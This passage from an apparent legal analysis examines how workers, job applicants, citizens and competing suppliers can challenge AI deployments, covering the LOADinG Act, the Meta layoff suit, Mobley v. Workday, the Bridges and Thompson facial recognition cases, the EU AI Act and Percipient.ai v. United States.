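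The objection is stronger for the Onondaga bot, which does take over work. If it answers routine calls well and frees call takers to handle cardiac arrests, the ban could make callers less safe, and a judge applying section 80(10) has no obvious way to take that into account. Conversely, a dangerous bot doing work that no employee had done before would not violate the section.

Unions reply that the law is meant to protect workers. The president of the Public Employees Federation called it "a rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce". An officer of that union told legislators that workers needed protection from losing their jobs to AI, according to the Empire Center, another critic of the law. That aim is legitimate, and employees are easier to move into new roles before a system launches than after. But it justifies the ban on displacement better than the ban on transferring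 duties when nobody is worse off. A law that allowed transfers with notice, retraining and a guarantee against layoffs would protect workers with less burden on the public. However, it would depend on employers keeping those promises, and the present rule is simpler to enforce.

### The same union under ordinary bargaining law

Thirteen months before the Onondaga suit became news, the CSEA contested automation in another county without relying on the statute. Clerks and paralegals at the Nassau County District Attorney's Office had spent ten years uploading police records and court dispositions, usually at night and often on overtime. The office then paid a technology company, SVAM, to automate the work. Newsday reports that Local 830 of the CSEA filed a charge with PERB on September 26, 2025, asking for an order to stop the automation and for members' lost wages.

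The union's contract has no provision specific to AI, but its local president told Long Island Press (2025) that a clause written around 2021 reserves members' work for members and not for subcontractors. The charge also relies on the duty to bargain. A New York public employer can generally decide what services to provide without negotiating, but PERB has long required bargaining before an employer gives people outside the bargaining unit work that only union members have done. It is less clear whether the same rule covers giving that work to software, and the office can argue that buying better tools is a management decision.

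It is uncertain whether a union could now also bring a case like Nassau's under the LOADinG Act, as the Manhattan Institute suggests. Lost overtime does not count as displacement, because the Act mentions only non-overtime hours. The union would have to rely on the ban on transferring duties, and the office could reply that a "robotic process" for uploading files is basic automation that does not directly affect the public. The clerks might do better under ordinary bargaining law.

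Bargaining law also lets the two sides trade, for example, automation for guaranteed overtime. The brief argues that a union cannot bargain away the statutory ban. In practice the union could offer not to sue, though a member who disliked the deal might still go to court.

Unions elsewhere have delayed similar systems without such a statute. In Hamilton County, Ohio, the emergency communications center put its plan for an AI answering system on hold after the communications officers sent a cease-and-desist letter objecting to "unilateral implementation", according to WCPO's *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold*. The county could return to the plan after talks.

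### Federal employees

US federal employees have much weaker rights over technology. Section 7106 of Title 5 of the United States Code, part of the federal bargaining statute, reserves to management decisions about an agency's mission, budget, organization and work assignments. Agencies bargain over the "technology, methods, and means of performing work" only if they choose to. If a federal agency decided to have a bot answer its phones, the union could not insist on negotiating that decision.

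The union can still insist on bargaining over management's procedures and over arrangements for employees the change harms. For the bot, that might mean advance notice, retraining and a rule that workers' appraisals won't suffer when the bot takes the easy calls. This resembles effects bargaining in the private sector, but federal unions have less leverage because their members cannot legally strike. New York's public employees cannot legally strike either, which makes their statutory ban more valuable.

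Many federal employees have since lost even their bargaining rights. In March and August 2025, President Trump signed orders removing a large number of agencies from the bargaining statute, using an exception for national security work. The March order included the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals nationwide, and that August the department ended most of its union contracts. Unions challenged the orders in court. Where an order applies, a nurse who objects to an AI triage tool has no union that can require the hospital to discuss it. Her position is then much like that of most private-sector workers, who have no union and must find a law that protects them individually.

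## Workers without a union: the Meta layoffs case

Most American workers harmed by an AI system have to rely on anti-discrimination law. US employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that no statute or contract forbids, so a worker usually has to show that the system put a protected group at a disadvantage. In July 2026, 26 current and former Meta employees made that argument in a federal court in California. They said Meta had used AI tools to choose whom to lay off, and that the tools penalized people for taking medical or family leave. The case appears to be the first of its kind against a major US company, according to Carrier Management (2026).

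### What the employees allege

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10 percent of its workforce, and on May 20 it notified the people it had selected. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the systems that the employees say fed into the selection, including an in-house AI assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, and productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, screen content and browser history. Dashboards also showed how much each person used AI tools, measured in tokens. The employees say Meta kept these systems running while people were on leave, which lowered those people's scores.

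For example, two engineers might each earn 100 points for every week they work, and the company might average their scores over 26 weeks. If one of them takes 12 weeks off to have a baby, her total is 1,400 points against her colleague's 2,600, and her average is 54 against 100, although she worked just as well. Dividing her total by the 14 weeks she worked would raise her average to 100 too.

The complaint contains 21 claims under federal and state law. One of the main statutes, the Family and Medical Leave Act, gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year and forbids employers to count that leave against them, but it does not protect someone who would have lost her job anyway. Other statutes in the complaint prohibit discrimination based on disability, sex and pregnancy. Several of these laws cover both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate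 impact, which occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. Disparate impact suits cases about algorithms well because plaintiffs don't have to prove that the software's designers intended to discriminate.

Meta denies that AI selected anyone for the layoffs. A human resources director, Linh Doan, declared that business leaders had made the decisions using neutral criteria such as job level, tenure, location and past performance ratings. That may not fully answer the complaint, because the employees also say that performance reviews depended partly on how much people used AI. If so, a manager who never opened an AI tool could still have relied on a skewed score when choosing whom to dismiss. Meta also denies that it considered AI usage in performance reviews.

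### The test for a preliminary injunction

The employees had signed agreements to take workplace disputes to private arbitration, one person at a time. The agreements still allowed them to seek temporary court orders, so they started arbitrations and asked the court to protect their jobs until the arbitrators ruled. They first sought a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the judge can consider a preliminary injunction. Courts apply essentially the same test to both.

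The Supreme Court set out its four parts in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about whales and the Navy's sonar. Judge William Orrick applied them to Meta on July 17, 2026:

| What the plaintiff must show | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| Likely success on the merits | "Serious questions", but not likely success |
| Likely irreparable harm without the order | Not shown, though four visa holders might show it later |
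| A balance of hardships in the plaintiff's favor | Not shown |
| An order that serves the public interest | Not shown |

"Serious questions" is a weaker finding than likely success. Federal courts in the western states accept it instead only if the balance of hardships tips sharply toward the plaintiff and the other two parts of the test are met. The employees' lawyers presented the phrase as confirmation that the case was moving forward, but the judge had mainly found that the two sides' sworn accounts conflicted and that nobody had yet tested Meta's.

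Job loss usually fails the second part of the test because a court can repair it with money. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a federal employee asked a judge to stop her dismissal while she appealed. She could get her job and pay back if she won the appeal. The Supreme Court held that her lost income and damaged reputation fell far short of irreparable harm, though it left room for extraordinary cases.

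Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* lists five harms that the Meta employees claimed. They said they would lose their health insurance, their protected leave, stock they had not yet earned and, for some, immigration status, as well as the chance to undo the layoffs once Meta had completed them. Judge Orrick held that arbitrators could remedy four of these harms with damages, back pay or similar relief.

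Orrick treated the immigration harm differently. Four of the employees held work visas that Meta sponsored, and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He wrote that this was likely irreparable harm but that he needed more information, and he ordered Meta to explain by July 23 why it had selected those four.

The employees' best argument on irreparable harm was about timing. Their lawyer, Barbara Cowan, told the judge there was "no do-over" for giving birth or having medical treatment. Meta's lawyer replied that the workers could keep their insurance and were losing only the employer's subsidy. That argument is legally sound, since an arbitrator can order Meta to refund the premiums. But family coverage without a subsidy often costs more than $2,000 a month, and a refund two years later doesn't help someone without savings who skipped treatment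 because she couldn't pay.

In October 2025, another judge in the same district blocked federal agencies from laying off staff during a government shutdown (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). The unions in that case disputed the agencies' power to carry out the layoffs, whereas the Meta employees accepted that Meta could cut 8,000 jobs and disputed how it chose whom to lay off.

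### Where the case stands

Meta completed the first layoffs on July 22 while the request for a preliminary injunction was still pending. From then on the employees needed an order putting them back in their jobs, which may be harder to get than an order keeping them there. In a case about other conduct by Meta, Orrick himself noted that a plaintiff who wants a defendant to take positive action must show that the law and facts "clearly favor" them (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022).

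On August 10 Meta argued that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations" and that the employees could get everything they wanted in arbitration (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). At a hearing on August 24, Orrick largely agreed, saying that the evidence did not persuade him the employees were likely to win and that an injunction was unlikely (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026). The employees wanted an independent audit of the layoffs, and he suggested they ask the arbitrators for it. News outlets had reported no written ruling by early December 2026.

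Arbitrators may give some of the employees money or their jobs back, but each case will be private. In *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026), Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer with no reported role in the case, said he expected confidential outcomes with little value as precedent. A worker who proved that a scoring tool was biased could not easily pass the evidence to a colleague with the same claim.

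### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants have got further by suing a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a human resources platform that many large employers use, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday cannot force applicants into arbitration because they sign no contract with it.

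Workday argued that it was not the employer. But the federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on that basis. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. The maker of a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer typed in would not be an agent, because the employer is still doing the screening. She warned that treating software differently from human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". The ruling did not find that Workday discriminated.

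On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. People join a collective action by opting in, whereas a class action for damages covers everyone in the group who does not opt out. Preliminary certification mainly allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants. More than 15,000 joined, which matters because one rejected applicant can't show a pattern.

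Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) describes two filings that Workday made on November 10, 2026. In one, it asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, arguing that there was no evidence that its AI features had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" the great majority of members, as membership requires. In the other, it opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it said would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argued that because each customer decides whether to switch the features on, the court would have to examine job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

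Workday's strongest argument is that the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If the AI made no difference to applicants' chances, the case fails. But those statements describe individual experiences, and the useful comparison would be how often each group of employers rejected older and younger applicants. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the other side contained no ages. More than three years into the lawsuit, the plaintiffs still lack some of the evidence they would need to prove the tool's effect, and the court has not yet decided whether that defeats the group claims.

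### What winning would change

Neither lawsuit challenges an organization's choice to use AI. If Meta had excluded protected leave from its scores and the results had fallen evenly across protected groups, it could have let software choose all 8,000 people to lay off. A US employer could generally make that choice by drawing lots, and an inaccurate tool is lawful under these statutes as long as its mistakes don't fall unfairly on a protected group.

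The nurse who thinks a triage tool misses sick patients therefore has no discrimination claim. She might have one if the hospital also scored nurses on patients seen per shift and counted her maternity leave as zero. If she won, the usual remedies would be compensation, reinstatement and a corrected score. A court can forbid a discriminatory practice, but the employer can normally keep using the software once it has fixed the problem. Unlike the Politico journalists, employees without a union have no general right to be told about the tool or to negotiate over it.

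As defenders of management prerogative argue, managers who expect lawsuits may still take care in advance, so the threat of liability can work like a condition on deployment. The law firm Holland & Hart tells employers that, however the Meta case ends, a metric can create legal risk even if it makes no reference to disability or leave. Excluding leave from a productivity score costs little, so even a small risk of paying damages may persuade a company to do it.

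The pressure on a company depends on how many injured people can sue and win. Suppose a tool wrongly costs 400 people their jobs, and each loses $400,000, for a total of $160 million. If one in 20 brings a claim and a quarter of those succeed, five people win and the company pays $2 million, a little more than 1 percent of the harm. That would still be enough to justify correcting a formula, but not to make the company give up a tool that saves it $10 million a year or delay a launch for a thorough audit.

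Liability can also encourage companies to look careful without being careful. A company that audits its tool creates records that an opponent may demand, while one that has a manager approve every name on the list can say that people decided, even if the manager checked little. Government enforcement has weakened too, because President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

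Suing vendors could apply more pressure. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software, so one judgment against it could change how the product works for all of them. A vendor that expects to be sued over its customers' hiring also has a reason to test its tool properly once, instead of leaving thousands of employers to test it themselves. The argument that liability constrains deployment is therefore fairly good for widely sold hiring software, but weak for a company's own tools, because the people they harm must each go to private arbitration.

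### Proving what the tool did

All of this assumes that someone can prove what the tool did. Orrick wrote that the Meta employees "were not in the rooms where it happened", and he felt bound to accept Meta's account because they had no evidence to rebut it. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* that the employees' lawyers publicly asked current and former staff to come forward. Plaintiffs usually get the other side's documents through discovery, but the employees' emergency request to keep their jobs came before that stage, so they would get this evidence only after losing their jobs.

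Two federal rules help a little. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, must normally identify the particular practice that caused it, but can challenge the whole process if its parts can't be separated. An employer that offers older workers severance in a group layoff in return for a waiver of age claims must give them a list of the job titles and ages of the people it selected and those it kept. No similar rule covers leave or disability, so the Meta employees could not use such a list to count how many people on leave had lost their jobs.

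Some states require employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. In Illinois, this requirement has covered hiring, promotion and dismissal since January 2026. New York City requires notice and a yearly bias audit for certain automated tools used in hiring and promotion, but not for those used in layoffs.

California rules in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. The retention requirement preserves evidence but does not require employers to tell anyone that a system exists. The legislature also passed SB 7, which would have required written notice before employers used such systems and a human decision-maker in dismissals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice rules were too broad. The sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney,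 introduced SB 947 in 2026 as a second attempt to regulate automated discipline and dismissal. California statutes normally take effect the January after they are enacted, so the bill could not have helped the employees Meta selected in May 2026.

From January 2027, separate state privacy rules will require many companies to give notice before using technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in decisions such as dismissals. Meta says people made its decisions, and if so, the rules would not apply. A rule covering any AI score a manager consults would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover many trivial uses, which was Newsom's complaint about SB 7.

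In January 2026, job applicants tried another way to get the information. They sued Eightfold AI, which builds profiles of candidates for employers, under credit-reporting laws. Those laws give people a right to see and correct what a reporting company says about them. If the laws cover Eightfold, an applicant could see her profile without first proving discrimination, but she still could not object to the employer's decision to use such profiles. In Britain, a person scanned by police cameras can bring a broader challenge by asking a court whether the law allows the system at all.

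## People scanned by the police: facial recognition in South Wales

On December 21, 2017, South Wales Police parked a camera van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff. Software compared the faces of passersby with photographs of people the police were looking for. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, says he came within about ten feet of the van. The following March he protested outside a defense exhibition in Cardiff, where the force was using the same system. No officer spoke to him on either day. In October 2018, supported by the civil liberties organization Liberty, he brought the first major court challenge in England and Wales to live facial recognition.

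### How the system compared faces

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) explains how the system worked. For each deployment the police compiled a watchlist, mainly from custody photographs. The software converted each photograph and each face the cameras picked up into a set of numbers describing the face, then scored how similar each passing face was to those on the watchlist. If a score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two images. If the officer thought they showed the same person, colleagues nearby could question or arrest that person. If no score passed the threshold, the system deleted the face and its numbers at once. Lowering the threshold flags more wanted people but also produces more false alarms.

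The Queen Street watchlists held 919 people, including, in effect, everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The software flagged ten passers-by, two of them wrongly, and the police made two arrests. At the exhibition, it correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report about the same event a year earlier, and the police took no action. Over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, the system may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who were of no interest to the police.

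### Why Bridges could sue

The system kept no record of the faces it failed to match, so nobody knows for certain whether it scanned Bridges. This could have ended his case, because under section 7 of the Human Rights Act 1998 only a "victim" can sue a public body for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights. A victim is generally someone the breach directly affects, which is a stricter test than the "sufficient interest" that judicial review usually requires. The police could have demanded proof, but for pragmatic reasons they accepted that he had been there, that the cameras had recorded him and that he was a victim.

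He would probably still have got a hearing without that concession. The European Court of Human Rights has long let people challenge secret surveillance without proving that they were watched, although South Wales Police had advertised its cameras rather than hiding them. The victim test also makes it harder for an organization like Liberty to sue in its own name, so campaigners often look for an individual to support.

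The stricter test applies only to claims based on Convention rights. Bridges also relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and a claimant needs only a sufficient interest to bring that claim. In England, the neighbor who objects to a public hospital's triage tool might therefore be able to argue that the hospital never checked it for racial bias, but would have no human rights claim without being a patient.

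### The loss in 2019 and the appeal in 2020

Bridges relied mainly on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. A public body may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The interference must also be proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify its effect on people's rights.

In September 2019 the High Court agreed that scanning a face interferes with private life, even if the system deletes the data almost instantly. But it dismissed the whole claim. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed it on three points out of five:

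| Question | High Court, 2019 | Court of Appeal, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Were the rules clear enough? | Yes | No |
| Were the two deployments proportionate? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the data protection impact assessment adequate? | Yes | No |
| Was the policy document on sensitive data adequate? | Left open | Left open |
| Did the police meet the equality duty? | Yes | No |

The appeal judges found that the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One document allowed the police to list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone. On location, the force could point only to a description of the kinds of events where it had already used the system.

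This led to the finding on the impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks that data protection law requires. The force had assumed that its use of the system complied with Article 8, so it had not examined the risks of giving officers so much discretion.

The ruling on the equality duty reaches further, because it applies to any public body that buys AI. The judges agreed with Bridges that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, and he did not have to show that it was. The supplier had refused, for commercial reasons, to release details of its training data. The judges held that this might be understandable but did not excuse the police, who cannot delegate the duty. Having an officer check every match did not satisfy the duty either, since people also make mistakes when identifying strangers.

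A police officer had testified that he saw no bias in the results. Of 290 alerts, 208 were false, and 98.5 percent of the false ones concerned white people. But it is impossible to judge from those figures whether the software is biased without knowing how many people of each race passed the cameras. For example, if the software wrongly flagged 20 of 10,000 white people and one of 100 Black people, about 95 percent of the false alerts would concern white people, but a Black person would be five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

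Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges considered the effect on him negligible. He argued that they should count everyone the cameras had scanned, but they held that a very slight impact does not become weightier because other people share it. This is the most contestable part of the judgment, because a system that barely affects each person can still change how a whole city uses its streets. The judges accepted that it may be appropriate to consider everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy, but they read Bridges's claim as a complaint about his own treatment on two days.

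### The declaration and what the police did next

Bridges had asked for declarations and damages. The Court of Appeal granted only a declaration, a statement that the police had acted unlawfully, and used the wording the police had proposed. By then both sides agreed that no other remedy was necessary. A declaration does not order anyone to do anything, but British public bodies normally comply, and a force that carried on unchanged would quickly have lost another case.

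South Wales Police did not appeal. It stopped its live deployments, rewrote its policy and, with London's Metropolitan Police, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. The laboratory sent volunteers past the cameras, so it knew how many people of each race and sex the software had scanned. In 2023 it reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or higher, but more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds. The force then resumed regular use. Bridges's case had therefore delayed the deployments and made them conditional on written criteria and a test for bias.

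### Thompson and Carlo against the Metropolitan Police

On February 23, 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people affected by violence. Facial recognition software had matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He sued in May with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who feared the cameras would deter people from protesting. The police accepted that both were victims.

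The Metropolitan Police replaced its facial recognition policy in September 2024 and agreed that December to pay Thompson a settlement, according to the High Court's judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The lawsuit may not have caused the change, because the force had decided to review its policy two months before it was filed. Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy, arguing that it still let officers use the cameras in almost any busy place.

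The policy allows live facial recognition in crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 meters across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for how fast crime is rising. In a district divided into 400 areas of this size, 100 would qualify for their crime rate and 100 for its increase. Between a quarter and half of the district could therefore qualify, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

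The court dismissed the claim on April 21, 2026. The judges held that a power can be broad without being arbitrary, and that the law forbids only arbitrary powers. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court's official summary, stresses that the limits on purpose, watchlists and location apply together, and that senior officers must authorize each deployment and consider whether it is proportionate. The court refused to admit a mathematician's reports on how much of London the policy covered, because the extent of coverage did not bear on whether the policy was lawful.

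The decision shows how little remains of the *Bridges* argument once a force has written proper rules, even permissive ones. The claimants did not make two better arguments. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, although they were challenging a general policy and the 2020 judges thought the effect on everyone might count in such a case. They also did not rely on the equality duty, although the software had misidentified a Black man. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also thinks this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

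By the end of April their campaign was raising money for an appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026). The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those the force had installed in Croydon in south London, because that would mean speculating about the future. In November, Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a trial in which 100 London officers carry handheld scanners. Under the judges' approach, opponents may need to bring a new case for each new use.

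### The planned UK law

Parliament may settle some of the questions the courts left open. The government considers the present rules "complicated and difficult to understand", Computer Weekly reported, and it intends to put new rules in its police reform bill, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. The same article says about 18 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales use live facial recognition in some form.

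On November 4, 2026, the government promised a law that would let police use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Bridges's lawyers had asked for a similar requirement of reasonable suspicion or a real probability, but the courts held that the Convention did not require it. The government's version is weaker, since a wanted person "could" be almost anywhere in a city.

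The government also plans mandatory independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. An injunction would be a stronger remedy than Bridges obtained, but the watchdog would decide whether to seek one. The announcement does not mention any new right for the people the cameras scan.

### SyRI and Lyons: who may sue over a whole system

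SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch government bodies combine data on matters such as tax, benefits, housing and debt to flag people for investigation as possible welfare cheats. Several civil society groups, led by the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They did not need to find a victim, because Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets an association or foundation sue to protect other people's interests if its own statutes commit it to doing so.

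On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 and had no binding force. The state had kept the risk model secret, so nobody could check it, and the court found that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The state did not appeal. Six months later, Bridges relied on the same article but lost on that balance. The outcomes differed partly because SyRI drew on far more personal information, and partly because of who sued. The SyRI case was brought by groups speaking for everyone in the database, who naturally asked the court to weigh the effect on all of them.

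US federal law is much more restrictive. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had stopped Adolph Lyons, who was unarmed, over a burned-out tail light and put him in a chokehold. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that he could seek damages but not an injunction. By then, police chokeholds in the city had killed at least 16 people. To get an injunction, Lyons would have had to show that police would probably stop him again, and either that Los Angeles officers choked everyone they stopped or that the city had ordered or authorized them to act that way. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that nobody could challenge the policy in federal court because nobody can prove that he will be choked next.

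Under that rule Thompson could seek damages for the stop, but his fear of another one would not be enough for an injunction. His best argument would be that he looks enough like his brother to trigger a false match, so another stop is fairly likely whenever his brother is on a watchlist. Bridges might have a stronger claim to standing than Lyons did, because the cameras scan everyone who passes. He would still need a cause of action, and American courts have generally not treated a face in public as private.

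The rule in Lyons limits what judges can order, but a suit for damages can still change police practice if the city agrees to the change in a settlement. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him with a shoplifter. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone.

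### Why companies are harder to challenge

Bridges's arguments would all have failed against a supermarket. The Human Rights Act and the equality duty bind public authorities and, for the most part, only those private bodies that perform public functions. Judicial review has a similar limit. Information Rights and Wrongs, a legal blog, discusses a 2025 case in which the Court of Appeal rejected the news company Tortoise Media's argument that the Conservative Party was performing a public function when it chose a new leader, who would become prime minister. By that standard, a supermarket that scans shoppers for known thieves is almost certainly not performing a public function.

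A public body needs legal authority for what it does, so a court can review whether its rules are good enough. Someone objecting to a company's conduct has to find a law against it, because companies may generally do anything the law does not forbid. Defenders of this distinction can say that shoppers can go elsewhere but nobody can choose a different police force, though this is less persuasive when one of Britain's four largest supermarket chains is tripling its use of facial recognition. Page argues in *Two cameras, two rules* that police and private operators should follow consistent standards, but the government plans only a separate code for businesses.

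A British shopper's main protection is data protection law, under which she can sue the company or complain to the Information Commissioner, the data regulator. The regulator has stronger powers than the judges used in *Bridges*, but those powers can take years to have an effect. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face database from images on the internet, more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company was still contesting the penalty in October 2026, and says the deletion order could end its business.

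Legislators can reverse the pattern. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect their face data without written consent, and the state's highest court has held that they don't have to prove any further harm. Civil liberties groups used the Act to obtain a 2022 settlement that bars Clearview from selling its database to most private businesses across the United States. The Act does not apply to state and local government, so people can use it to sue a shop but not the police.

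### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, covers both public bodies and companies. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or suspects in serious crimes. Even for these, police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Police in the EU face tighter limits than the planned British law would impose.

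Since August 2, 2026, Article 85 has let anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority. The person complaining does not need to have been harmed, so the neighbor and a campaign group both qualify. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work, and the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or an order against the organization. For now, complaints can mostly concern banned practices, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2, 2027. From then on, public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using many such systems, and people will be able to complain about those that don't.

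Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organization relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 also formally took effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed both the high-risk duties and the rules defining which systems are high-risk. The right will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Other laws can also restrict it, which matters most in police cases.

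An EU resident in Thompson's position could use article 86 to learn that software had matched him with his brother, and perhaps use that information in a claim for damages. He could not use the article to have the cameras removed. Neither article helps a company that believes a public body has bought the wrong AI system, but procurement law may allow it to challenge the purchase.

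## A competing supplier: Percipient.ai v. United States

In January 2021 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets images and maps for the US military and intelligence services, hired the contractor CACI to build a system that included AI for analyzing images. Percipient.ai already sold software that it believed could do the image analysis. It spent two years trying to get the agency to consider the software, then sued. It lost in August 2025 because it had never bid for CACI's contract.

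### A product that fit half the contract

Lyskawa (2025), in *Fed. Circ. Says AI Co. Not 'Interested Party' In Bid Protest*, puts the value of the project, called SAFFIRE, at $376.4 million. The agency wanted a repository for storing and sharing intelligence data, as well as computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. Percipient's lawyers, Clement, Hume and Kaplan (2025), say in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that such software can search surveillance video and online photographs to work out who was in a certain place. Percipient's product, Mirage, did only the computer vision, so the company did not bid.

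It relied instead on section 3453 of Title 10 of the United States Code, which dates from 1994. The section requires defense agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable" instead of paying someone to develop new ones. On contracts above $5 million for custom products or services, agencies must also make sure the main contractor researches what is already on the market. Congress had reason to include the second duty, because a contractor that earns money by developing software has little incentive to look for someone else's.

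*Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (Stoll, 2024), the first appeal ruling, gives Percipient's version of events, which the judges assumed to be true because the case ended before a trial. CACI first told Percipient "That ship has sailed", which the agency later called a miscommunication. In December 2021 an agency representative watched a demonstration and said Mirage met all the agency's requirements for analysis. Percipient then lent the software for free, but the agency ran only four searches in twelve weeks and afterwards explained that it had tested Mirage as a different kind of product. Meanwhile, CACI set out to build its own software. In January 2023 Percipient asked the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the US government, to make the agency obey section 3453, but did not ask it to cancel CACI's contract.

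### Who counts as an "interested party"

The Tucker Act, which lets companies sue over federal purchases, gives standing to an "interested party" that objects to a solicitation (an invitation to bid), the award of a contract, or "any alleged violation of statute or regulation in ...". The Act does not define "interested party". Percipient relied only on the third ground.

In June 2024 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears all appeals about federal contracts, ruled 2–1 that Percipient could sue. Judge Kara Stoll reasoned that the company had offered a product that would have had a substantial chance of being chosen if the agency had followed the law. At the government's request, the full court reconsidered the case and held 7–4 on August 28, 2025, that Percipient lacked standing. Stoll wrote the dissent.

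| What the complainant objects to | Who may object, according to the majority | Who may object, according to the dissent |
|---|---|---|
| A solicitation | Actual or prospective bidders | Would-be bidders |
| An award | Actual or prospective bidders | Actual bidders |
| A breach of procurement law | Actual or prospective bidders | Anyone whose direct economic interest the breach affects |

In *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. US* (Hughes, 2025), the majority reasoned that "interested party" should have the same meaning throughout the sentence because it appears there only once. Congress had already defined the term in a 1984 law on contract competition as an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the award, and the majority concluded that Congress carried that meaning over into the Tucker Act in 1996. In 2001 the same court had used the definition to turn away federal employees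 who objected when an agency outsourced their work. Congress had also twice considered giving subcontractors a right to protest, and both times left it out.

The dissent also gave "interested party" a single meaning, someone with a direct economic interest that the challenged action affects. But who qualifies depends on which action is being challenged. The government's own lawyer had conceded that more people could object to a solicitation than to an award. Stoll argued that the 1984 definition covered only disputes about contracts and solicitations, so it did not fit a breach that happens after the award.

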